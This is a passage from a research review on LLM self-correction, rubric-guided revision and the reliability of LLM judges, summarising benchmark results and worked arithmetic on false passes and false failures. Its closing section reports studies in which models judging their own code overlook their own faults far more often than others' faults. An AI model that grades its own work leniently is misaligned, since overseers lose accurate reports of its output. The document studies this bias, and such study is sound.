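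### Gains and losses from unreadable answers

Another problem with the GSM8K results is that many of the first answers were surprisingly bad. Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.9% and Gemma-3-27B scored 21.2%, while GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% on the same questions in 2023. Something about how the models had to answer, such as a tight limit on length, probably held them back.

A weak first attempt can make revision look better than it is. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) study one version of this problem in *The Calibration Floor*. A scoring program counts a final answer as wrong if it can't find it in the model's text. If the program can't find the first answer but can find the second, it may record a recovery even though the model had the right answer from the start.

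They split each change in accuracy into three parts:

- the change on questions where the program could read both answers
- gains on questions where only the revised answer was readable
- losses on questions where only the first answer was readable

Only the first part could plausibly reflect better or worse reasoning. In 12 settings where a meaningful share of first answers were unreadable, the other two parts together tended to outweigh it.

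Changing the prompts could reverse the apparent effect of self-correction. Under the original prompts, revisions often ran out of space before they reached an answer, so self-correction seemed harmful. After Chen and colleagues repaired the prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, and self-correction seemed to help. On questions where both the first and revised answers were readable, self-correction made little difference with either set of prompts.

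The researchers also took each model's existing reasoning and forced the model to finish it with an answer in a permitted format. Across 14 settings, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect and the effect on readable pairs. Part of the gap remained in the two settings with the largest effects, so formatting doesn't explain all of it. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, really did change many answers, often for the worse, while models with 4 to 12 billion parameters mostly kept theirs.

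Zhang gives counts of unreadable answers for only two models. OLMo-3-7B had 18 unreadable first answers among 1,319, far too few to account for its score of 40.4%. Zhang gives no count for Llama-3.1-8B, so its 25.5-point gain could reflect an unknown mix of repaired formatting, a second chance to work through the problem, and real correction. The break-even arithmetic holds either way, but the 35.0% recovery rate may be a poor measure of the model's ability to find its own mistakes.

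### Mistakes that the model imagines

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined why answers changed, using *MatSciBench*, a benchmark of 1,340 college-level materials science problems. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on the 1,025 problems without images. Each model solved a problem, looked for faults in its solution, and revised it accordingly.

Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, lowering accuracy by 2.1 points. Combined with the published accuracies, these counts imply that the models changed about 10% of their correct answers to wrong ones and corrected about 14% of their wrong answers. At those rates, self-correction lowers accuracy when the starting accuracy is above about 58%, and these models started at around 67%.

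In 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong, the model criticised a correct solution and then changed it, an error Zhang and colleagues call false problem identification. One problem in the benchmark asks for the yield strength of a spring steel, which is the square root of twice the resilience times the stiffness, or 926 MPa. In a hypothetical example of this error, the model calculates 926 MPa, decides in its review that the factor of two doesn't belong in the formula, and changes its answer to 655 MPa.

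The other causes were much less common. Needless changes to rounding or precision accounted for 8.7% of the spoiled answers, and new calculation errors for 6.9%. The model confused facts in 6.0% of cases and invented constraints in 5.4%. Problems with reading off the final answer caused only 3.3%, so the formatting effects in *The Calibration Floor* can't explain much of the harm here.

When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually repeated it (56.1%) or replaced it with a different wrong answer (28.1%). Most successful repairs fixed faulty formulas, calculations or concepts, in roughly equal shares. The models could therefore fix real errors, but they lost accuracy because they also wrongly identified errors in correct work.

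The losses were largest on easy problems, at 2.6 points, and smallest on hard ones, at 1.1. The break-even formula suggests this is because models get more of the easy problems right at first, so they have more correct answers that revision can make wrong.

Asking a model to locate its own error can also make it less likely to correct that error. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5's recovery rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%, when the prompt included the model's own guess at where the error was. A wrong guess presumably leads the model to revise the wrong part of its answer, as mistaken feedback from a judge would in guided refinement.

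### Tasks where the model can check its answer

If false alarms cause most of the harm, self-correction should work better on tasks where checking an answer is easy. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task with this in mind. The clearest case was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The model gets a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and has to set every variable so that all the clauses hold. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

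All five models improved. Mistral Large rose from about 35% to about 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the initial errors.

The results looked very different on a set of 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. Stav and colleagues report each transition as a share of all questions. Converting those shares into recovery and harm rates makes the contrast much sharper:

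| Model | SAT recovery | SAT harm | HLE recovery | HLE harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Every model still gained accuracy on HLE. Claude Haiku started with 22 right answers and changed 17 of them to wrong ones, but it also corrected 22 wrong answers, for a net gain of five. It gained only because its initial accuracy was 11%. If it had spoiled right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates from a starting accuracy above about 14%, it would have lost accuracy.

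Rates like these also resemble guessing. A model that ignored its draft and picked at random from six options would correct 17% of its wrong answers and replace 83% of its right ones with wrong ones. The gains for Claude Haiku and Mistral on HLE were not statistically significant. The gains for DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite were significant, but came with harm rates above 50%.

Stav and colleagues also studied 23 reasoning tasks from the BBEH benchmark and had two language models rate how easy each task's answers are to verify. Average gains from self-correction tended to be larger on tasks with answers rated easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (correlation 0.54). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations.

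The BBEH gains may be partly due to a difference between the prompts. The first prompt asked for a short answer or a single letter, while the revision prompt told the model it could think step by step. The HLE prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning both times, so the HLE results don't have this confound.

Huang and colleagues had criticised the same kind of unequal comparison in 2023. For example, Self-Refine included a task of writing a sentence that contains many given concepts, and its feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1%. Rubrics raise the same issue, because a developer who already has the criteria could show them to the model before it writes anything.

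The SAT result is the most relevant to rubrics because each clause works like a criterion that the answer either meets or fails, and the question lists every clause. Stav and colleagues also prompted the models to go through the clauses one by one. The models had an explicit checklist that was easy to apply, though they had no outside judge. Few open-ended tasks provide a checklist like this, and Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing or summarisation.

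In Codenames, one of the study's word games, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to review its clue without a clear standard, Claude Haiku changed it in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often and scored slightly higher after revision.

### How well the 2023 result has held up

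The title of Huang and colleagues' paper now looks too strong as a general claim. The SAT gains are large, consistent across five models, and hard to attribute to chance. On GSM8K, 18 of the 28 models in Zhang's study held steady or improved. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning, started at 95.5%, the same score as GPT-4 in 2023, but rose to 95.9%, while GPT-4 had fallen by four points.

Their diagnosis has held up better than the title. Models still have trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as the false alarms in *MatSciBench* show. Four of the five models tested there scored 1.2 to 4.2 points lower with self-correction than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. These losses are much smaller than GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA, but self-correction also used extra computation.

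Zhang also tried a learned filter that selected which answers to revise, and in some settings it beat both revising everything and revising nothing. Zhang tested no commercial frontier models, and the strongest systems in the other studies are no longer current, so today's best models may have lower harm rates.

Unguided revision should also be compared with other uses of the same amount of computation. One round of Huang and colleagues' procedure takes three calls to the model. In a separate test, they had GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K question three times and took the majority answer, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%. Stav and colleagues left that kind of comparison to future work. Majority voting requires answers that a program can match with one another, so it offers little help with a legal essay or a research report. Unguided revision also barely helped on the open-ended problems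 in *REFINEBENCH*.

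## How much models improve when told which criteria they failed

On the open-ended problems where unguided revision barely helped, models improved a great deal once they knew which criteria they had failed. In the largest test of this, *REFINEBENCH*, Lee and colleagues ran 34 models with and without guidance, for up to five drafts per problem.

### What the benchmark asks for

Of the 1,000 problems, 321 are in mathematics, 185 in humanities and social science, 163 in statistics and 142 in law. The other 189 come from seven smaller fields, including physics and chemistry. Lee and colleagues took the problems from Stanford University problem sets, the California bar exam, essay tests at three South Korean universities, and Humanity's Last Exam. Some have a single right answer, and others require an essay or a proof.

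Many of the criteria concern the reasoning. In one chemistry problem, the model has to find the structure of an unknown compound. The eight criteria cover whether the answer uses the molar mass, the infrared spectrum, the products of several reactions and other clues. None covers whether the final structure is right, so an answer could use all the evidence, meet every criterion and still be wrong.

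### Full-pass rates with and without guidance

The table gives full-pass rates, in percent, for nine of the 34 models.

| Model | First draft | After four unguided revisions | After one guided revision | After four guided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 74.8 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
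| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5 | 8.6 | 54.6 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 44.9 | 70.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 6.5 | 4.7 | 40.2 | 59.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, no model's full-pass rate changed by more than 2.6 points over four revisions, and 20 of the 34 models ended lower than they started. With guidance, every model improved. The median final rate was about 75%, and 11 models ended above 90%. GPT-4o reached only 70.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model to pass 90%, although Lee and colleagues describe scores above 90% as the norm for commercial models and for most open models with at least 70 billion parameters.

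Most of the improvement came in the first guided revision. Claude Opus 4.1's first drafts met 64.5% of their criteria on average, so a draft that failed any criteria failed about four. More than three-quarters of these failing drafts met every criterion after one revision. If each fix succeeded or failed independently, the model would have to fix more than 90% of the failed criteria, without breaking any it had already met, to get that result.

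By the same arithmetic, a small model can fix most of its failed criteria and still rarely produce an answer that passes in full. LLaMA-3.1-8B's first drafts failed about eight criteria each. Even if the model fixed four in five of them, only about one draft in six would pass in full, close to its actual rate of 15.9% after one revision. Lee and colleagues conclude that small models can't refine their answers even with guidance, but a low full-pass rate is weak evidence for that.

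Some of the published average rubric scores for the guided runs look like copying errors, so the full-pass rates are a safer measure of what guidance achieved. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the guided average scores nearly match the full-pass rates in every round, and the average for first drafts is 1.4%, compared with 17.9% in the table for unguided runs. For DeepSeek-R1, the guided average scores and full-pass rates are identical.

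Small models of about the same size can differ in how often their revisions make an answer worse. In *CriticGen*'s tests, Mistral-7B made the answer worse on the criterion it was addressing in 27.42% of cases, more than twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B.

GPT-5's first drafts had the second-highest full-pass rate, yet it finished behind GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. This may be because Lee and colleagues capped output at 10,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up on thinking before it finishes its answer. GPT-5's first drafts fit that explanation. Those that failed at least one criterion met only about 36% of their criteria on average, compared with about 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as if some of the answers were missing altogether.

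### Drafts that get worse without failing more often

The full-pass rate doesn't fall when an answer that was already failing gets worse. Suppose ten answers are each graded on ten criteria, and one meets all ten while the other nine meet four each. If each of those nine then fails one more criterion, the average rubric score falls from 46% to 37%, but the full-pass rate stays at 10%. Something similar happened in the unguided runs.

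| Model, unguided | Full-pass rate, first and fifth drafts | Average rubric score, first and fifth drafts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 → 7.9 | 44.8 → 34.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 6.5 → 4.7 | 47.3 → 37.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 4.7 → 4.6 | 35.0 → 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 → 31.3 | 72.5 → 71.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 → 29.1 | 53.4 → 58.6 |

Unguided revision lowered average scores for 21 of the 34 models, including all 13 that were not reasoning models, so it was more harmful than the flat full-pass rates suggest.

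Lee and colleagues tracked what stayed right and what changed between drafts for DeepSeek-R1, which lost the most. The shares they report add up to the average rubric score rather than the full-pass rate, so they must count criteria, although the paper describes them as transitions between correct and incorrect responses.

Little changed between the first and second drafts. The third draft failed about 43% of the criteria the second had met, and met only about 14% of those the second had failed. After that, the model's score barely changed.

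The model's reasoning also shrank by 69.7% after its first draft, and a keyword search found far fewer phrases associated with checking and correcting itself. On a probability problem about throwing balls into boxes, it tried several approaches in the first turn, but by the third it mostly reviewed its answer and concluded that nothing needed refining. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model only polishes its existing answer.

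That explanation doesn't fit the timing very well. The reasoning shrank before the second draft, but the rubric score fell by only half a point on that draft. The large drop came on the third. Some third drafts may also have commented on the previous answer instead of restating it, which would lead the judge to mark criteria as failed even though the earlier text had met them. The keyword counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

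The effect of unguided revision also varied by subject. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while changes in science and mathematics ranged from −1.2 to 2.5 points. With 142 law problems, those two gains amount to about 11 and 7 more problems fully passed, so they are suggestive at best. Unguided revision may help with bar exam essays because a candidate can often earn credit by raising one more issue.

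### Finding a fault and fixing it

A model may fail to improve its draft because it doesn't see what is wrong, or because it sees the problem but can't fix it. In the guided runs, the strongest models fixed nearly all the failures GPT-4.1 identified once they were told about them, which rules out inability to fix the problem as the explanation for most of those failures.

In some runs, models saw the whole rubric but no verdicts, which helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the verdicts. By the fifth draft, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.4 points higher with guidance than without it. Access to the rubric alone accounts for 44.5 of those points, and the judge's verdicts account for the other 18.9. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the rubric accounts for 43.6 points and the verdicts for 21.5.

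Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That seems right, but a model can fail to identify what needs fixing in two ways. It may not know what a good answer to the question should contain, or it may know and misjudge whether its draft contains it. About two-thirds of the gain came from fixing the first problem. That part of the gain may reflect how much a task-specific rubric adds to the question more than how well models criticize their own drafts.

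When models received feedback on only half of each rubric, they fixed most of the named failures but struggled with the rest. This also suggests that they worked through the list they were given, since a general rethink should have improved the unnamed faults as well. The rubric's design makes this more likely, because Lee and colleagues wanted criteria that overlapped as little as possible, so fixing one does little to fix another.

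Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with a larger reasoning budget, but when it wasn't told which criteria it had failed, its score barely changed from draft to draft at any budget. Unguided revision helped Claude Sonnet 4 much more on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where it gained 13.4 points, than on *REFINEBENCH*, where it gained 0.8. The AIME gain amounts to only about four of 30 problems, but it fits the evidence that models revise better when they can check their own answers.

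### Feedback compared with more attempts

Part of a guided model's gain could come from having several attempts. The unguided runs control for this only partly, because a model can stop before using all its drafts. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison across seven benchmarks and 16 models. They gave each model either five independent attempts at a task or up to five in sequence, with feedback after each failure. In both cases, the task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

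Feedback helped most on CLBench DKR, a benchmark of reasoning in specialist domains. On 28 shared tasks, no model solved more than about 14% (four tasks) with independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% (14 tasks) with feedback. The sample is small, but luck over five attempts can't easily explain a gap that large.

Yen and colleagues found that models tended to fix far more of the failed requirements when the critiques were written with access to the grading rubric. They also found that some revisions ignored the feedback, and that some models resubmitted their attempt unchanged.

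Feedback can also change which model is best and how far apart models score. On AdvancedIF, a test of complex instructions, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7 when they learned which requirements they had missed. On HumanEval Pro, a programming test, the gap grew from 10.8 points to 51.7 when models saw the details of failed tests. A model can usually tell what to add once it knows which instruction it missed, but after a failed test it knows the output is wrong and still has to find the cause in its code. Feedback from failed tests may therefore reward debugging skill that independent attempts don't measure.

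Yen and colleagues simulated a developer choosing one of four models for a revision loop after trying each on ten HumanEval Pro tasks. With feedback, the chosen model solved 70.8% of new tasks when the developer chose by success in independent attempts, and 96.8% when the developer chose by success in three attempts with feedback. The trial with feedback also cost less.

Test results also don't help when faulty code runs without raising an error. *RubricRefine* beat an older method that retries after execution errors mainly in cases where the code returned a wrong answer but raised no error, so the older method did not retry. A check against written requirements can catch such a fault before the code runs.

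### Coding agents in 2026

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, tested rubric feedback on longer work. They reconstructed 129 tasks from real sessions between users and coding agents, including the files and software each user started with. Agents attempted the tasks, and a judge model scored the results from 0 to 2 on 11 dimensions, using the source code and evidence from running it. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, code quality 35% and user experience 15%.

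Other agents then diagnosed the weaknesses and wrote a revision request. Across 19 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, one revision raised the total score by 10.05 points on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in Claude Code gained the most, at 19.28 points.

These gains are solid but much smaller than those on *REFINEBENCH*, where Claude Opus 4.1's average rubric score rose by about 32 points after one guided revision. One likely reason is that Shi and colleagues used the same 11 dimensions for every task. The diagnosing agents had to work out for themselves what a particular program should do, because they couldn't tell from a low score for code execution. A full application also has more parts that must work together than an exam answer does.

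The 10.05-point gain is relative to the first version, so it includes whatever the agents would have gained from a second attempt without feedback. Another limitation is that the same rubric was used for both the feedback and the final score, as on *REFINEBENCH*, though Shi and colleagues calibrated their judge against human scores, which makes the ratings more credible.

### Corrections from users

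Chatbot users give feedback without a rubric. In a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, Lee and colleagues found that about one query in ten asked for a revision. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such feedback helps. They had Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether each revision had resolved the issue.

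On 1,000 cases from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues with feedback and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it. These figures are rough, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the judge on a sample of the real cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The researchers also created cases with known errors by taking 500 difficult questions answered by OpenAI's o3 and planting a single error in each answer, in four different ways. In one example, a database command to delete inactive users loses its condition and so deletes every user. Agreement between humans and the judge was much higher on these cases (0.81). The researchers gave three levels of feedback on the planted errors, from just "wrong" to an explanation of the fix.

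| What the model learns | Gemini 3 Flash, errors fixed | Qwen3-8B, errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Almost half of Qwen3-8B's total gain came only when the feedback supplied the fix, so knowing where the problem lay was often not enough. Gemini 3 Flash gained about three points at each step, but it had little room to improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two middle levels on 400 cases each rather than 2,000, so small differences between the rows don't mean much. The paper's text and tables give slightly different figures for Qwen3-8B, but the gain is large in both.

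Both models did surprisingly well with no feedback, given how little unguided revision achieved on *REFINEBENCH*. The planted errors were easier to find because each answer had one local fault in otherwise strong work, and a reversed condition or missing step often clashes with the text around it. On *REFINEBENCH*, models had to find every fault in their own attempts at hard problems, and their omissions often came from gaps in their knowledge of what the answer needed.

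The study also suggests why earlier researchers had found user feedback unhelpful. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the feedback, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's unguided revision more often than the guided one (37.8% against 27.2%, with the rest ties). Don-Yehiya and colleagues isolated 205 planted errors that only the guided revision had fixed, and it preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of those cases. It did so in 34% of the equivalent real cases, though the weak human agreement makes that result less reliable.

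Revisions without feedback contained more style changes, and the judge seems to have rewarded these and missed the remaining error. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors fixable without help, and 72.2% for errors fixable only with feedback. An overall preference between two drafts is therefore a poor measure of guided refinement, because the judge can easily miss the one change that the feedback was about.

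### When good feedback isn't enough

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a limit to improvement even under generous conditions. The study tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine tasks with known answers. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, the worked solution if there was one, and all earlier attempts, then explained the error without revealing the answer. A program masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The model could receive feedback and try again for up to ten rounds.

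Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the AIME, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the good feedback. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points. No model got above 20% on multiplication problems that applied hexadecimal rules to ordinary digits. The models fell short even though the procedure stopped at the first right answer, which prevented them from revising it into a wrong one.

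Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME with explanatory feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points higher than with the same minimal feedback. Detailed feedback helped most on problems that needed several steps of reasoning.

To find out why errors remained, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that the two Claude variants left unsolved on four of the tasks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but the model hadn't used it properly. Most of the rest involved faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with these labels 96% of the time. The 100% figures are less striking because they come from the AIME and GPQA, where few problems remained unsolved.

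Models also repeated answers that had already failed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model with ten attempts could get every question right by never choosing the same option twice, but models often returned to the same one or two options. Raising the randomness of their answers barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but accuracy stayed below the target.

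Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures but mostly ruled candidates out. A model's confidence in its first answer, the popularity of the subject and the number of reasoning steps didn't predict whether the model would improve. Different models also got stuck on different questions. The classification doesn't separate failing to accept a correction from failing to carry it out, so "resistance" may be the wrong word for some of these failures. For example, a model can understand that it made a mistake in a multiplication and still be unable to do the multiplication correctly.

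### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.1 eventually passed nearly every rubric on *REFINEBENCH*, while Claude 3.7 remained stuck on AIME problems even with help from a tutor that had the answers. The difference between the models can't explain much of this gap, because Claude 3.7 also reached 93.3% in *REFINEBENCH*'s guided runs.

The tasks have different requirements. On *REFINEBENCH*, the model can often satisfy a criterion by adding a passage, and some criteria give away the answer. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, the feedback was designed to leave out the result needed to succeed, so the model still had to solve the problem. Qwen3-8B's results with planted errors fit this explanation, since it improved most when the feedback contained the fix.

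Rubrics also let partial progress accumulate. If a draft fixes three of four failed criteria, the next feedback message lists the one that remains. On a mathematics problem with one numerical answer, a draft that corrects two of three mistakes is still wrong, though good feedback may point out the third.

The two studies also grade answers differently. GPT-4.1 might give credit to a fluent but mistaken passage, whereas a program checks AIME answers against the correct number. Some of the gap between the studies could therefore come from revisions that GPT-4.1 credits even though they are incorrect.

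*REFINEBENCH* could help test these explanations because it contains both open-ended problems and problems with a single right answer. The published guided rates combine the two, but the guided drafts for single-answer problems could be scored separately, using only their final answers. If accuracy rose about as much as full-pass rates did, that would suggest that named criteria help models solve problems. A much smaller rise would suggest that models had mainly learned what the judge would check.

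## How well a model can tell which criteria it failed

In guided refinement, the model revises according to the judge's feedback, including any mistakes in it. If the judge marks a failed criterion as met (a false pass), the feedback leaves out a real fault, and the next draft will probably keep it. If the judge marks a met criterion as failed (a false failure), the model gets an instruction to fix something that was already right. It may waste effort, or it may spoil a correct passage, as models did in plain self-correction when they found imaginary faults in their *MatSciBench* solutions.

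### Why feedback gets less reliable as drafts improve

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, on met and failed criteria alike, and a draft meets 7 of its 10 criteria. On average, the judge correctly flags 2.7 of the 3 failed criteria and wrongly flags 0.7 of the 7 met ones, so 79% of its flags are right. If the next draft meets 9 of the 10, the judge flags an average of 0.9 failed criteria and 0.9 met ones, so half of its flags are wrong.

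| Criteria the draft meets | Real faults flagged | Met criteria flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 7 of 10 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 79% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |

In general, if a draft meets a share $m$ of its criteria, and the judge flags a share $d$ of the failed criteria and a share $e$ of the met ones, then

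$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{(1-m)\,d}{(1-m)\,d + m\,e}$$

The judge is equally good in every row of the table, but a smaller share of its flags are correct when the draft is better, because a better draft has fewer failed criteria to find and more met criteria to misjudge. For the same reason, a positive result from a screening test is less likely to be correct when the disease is rare.

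The judge's passes become more reliable at the same time. About 4.5% of them are wrong when the draft meets 7 of the ten criteria, and about 1.2% when it meets 9. But a loop that runs until every criterion passes will revise a perfect draft if the judge wrongly fails even one criterion. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a perfect draft has a 35% chance of passing all ten checks, so the loop would send it back about two times in three.

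In *ShellBench*, a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a current judge. GPT-6.1 Sol, at high reasoning effort, opened the files an agent had produced and graded one criterion at a time. Human annotators graded a sample of the same criteria without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with 186 of its 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of its 80 failures (80%). By the annotators' count, the agents had met 73% of these criteria, so the result is very close to the 7-of-10 row. Some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. Even so, a one-in-five error rate among flagged failures is high for a loop that turns every flag into an instruction.

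### How accurate judges are

A single accuracy figure can hide either kind of mistake. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports an extreme case from IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as "no commas". Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, judged 89% of the instructions correctly, but it marked as followed 141 of the 143 instructions that its own answers had broken. Its accuracy was high because it approved nearly everything and the answers did follow most of their instructions. As the judge in a revision loop, it would report almost no faults.

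Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of failed criteria that it fails, so a judge that passes every criterion scores 50%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 18 judges on 2,458 human-labelled verdicts. Some verdicts were on research reports of about 7,000 tokens, and others were on logs of coding agents' work, which averaged 49,000 tokens.

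Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding logs, at 89.4%. Human annotators, scored against the final agreed labels, averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the logs, so the best models were about as reliable as people. Weak models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% on the reports, barely better than a coin toss.

Peng and colleagues made the judge's task easier by removing criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or made up of several conditions. Even with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, if the judge were equally accurate on met and failed criteria, about a third of the failures it reported on drafts that met 9 of 10 criteria would be false alarms.

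One of their examples shows how a judge can pass a response that fails a criterion. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant refuses, citing a confidential rule from its hidden instructions. The criterion is that the assistant should not reveal those instructions. The judge passes the response because it protected the key, even though it disclosed the rule.

Cheaper judges do worse on less carefully vetted labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three fast, low-priced language models and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. All five matched the human labels 70% to 81% of the time on yes/no criteria for students' chemistry answers and medical chatbot replies.

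Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4.1, the judge behind the *REFINEBENCH* results, with experts who had doctorates. The experts decided whether each of 100 answers from 18 models met one randomly chosen criterion. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 90% of the time, and five other judges agreed 81% to 85% of the time. With only 100 verdicts, GPT-4.1's true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. The check also doesn't separate criteria the judge wrongly passed from those it wrongly failed.

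The guided runs offer a clue about which kind of mistake is more common. After one guided revision, GPT-4.1 failed only 3.4% of the criteria on Claude Opus 4.1's drafts. Even if all of those verdicts were wrong, its false-failure rate on these drafts was far below the 10% in the worked example. Most of GPT-4.1's mistakes may be false passes, which would hide faults from the model and inflate the final scores. Or a passage written to satisfy a named criterion may do so plainly enough that the judge rarely misses it, in which case the loop's feedback would stay reliable for longer.

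Other judges often mark criteria as failed when experts consider them met. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three language-model judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the failures that experts had identified, but with only 22% to 49% of the passes. If such a judge graded a draft that met 7 of 10 criteria, fewer than half of the failures it flagged would be real. The researchers suggest that the judges were stricter than the experts about partly met criteria. If so, some of the false flags could still prompt useful additions.

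Asked again, the same judge would probably repeat most of these mistakes. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. A better remedy is to find out which criteria the judge gets wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends measuring false passes and false failures separately for each line of a checklist. A developer could then reword a criterion that causes many false failures, or stop sending it as feedback.

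### When a model judges its own answer

Self-refinement in the strict sense has the model judge its own draft. Pombal and colleagues tested whether this makes false passes more likely. They used 12 models from five families, and each model judged its own answers and those of the other 11. The tests covered three benchmarks:

- IFEval has 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check.
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each unit test served as one criterion. The judge had to say whether the code would pass.
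- HealthBench has criteria written by physicians, many of them subjective. With no definitive verdicts to compare against, the researchers used a majority vote of five of the models.

For each judge, they calculated a self-preference ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

The false-pass rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. The ratio divides the judge's false-pass rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from models outside its family. A ratio of 1 means that the judge overlooks its own faults as often as those of unrelated models. The table shows results for eight of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

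| Judge | Accuracy on all verdicts | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models' code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
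| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

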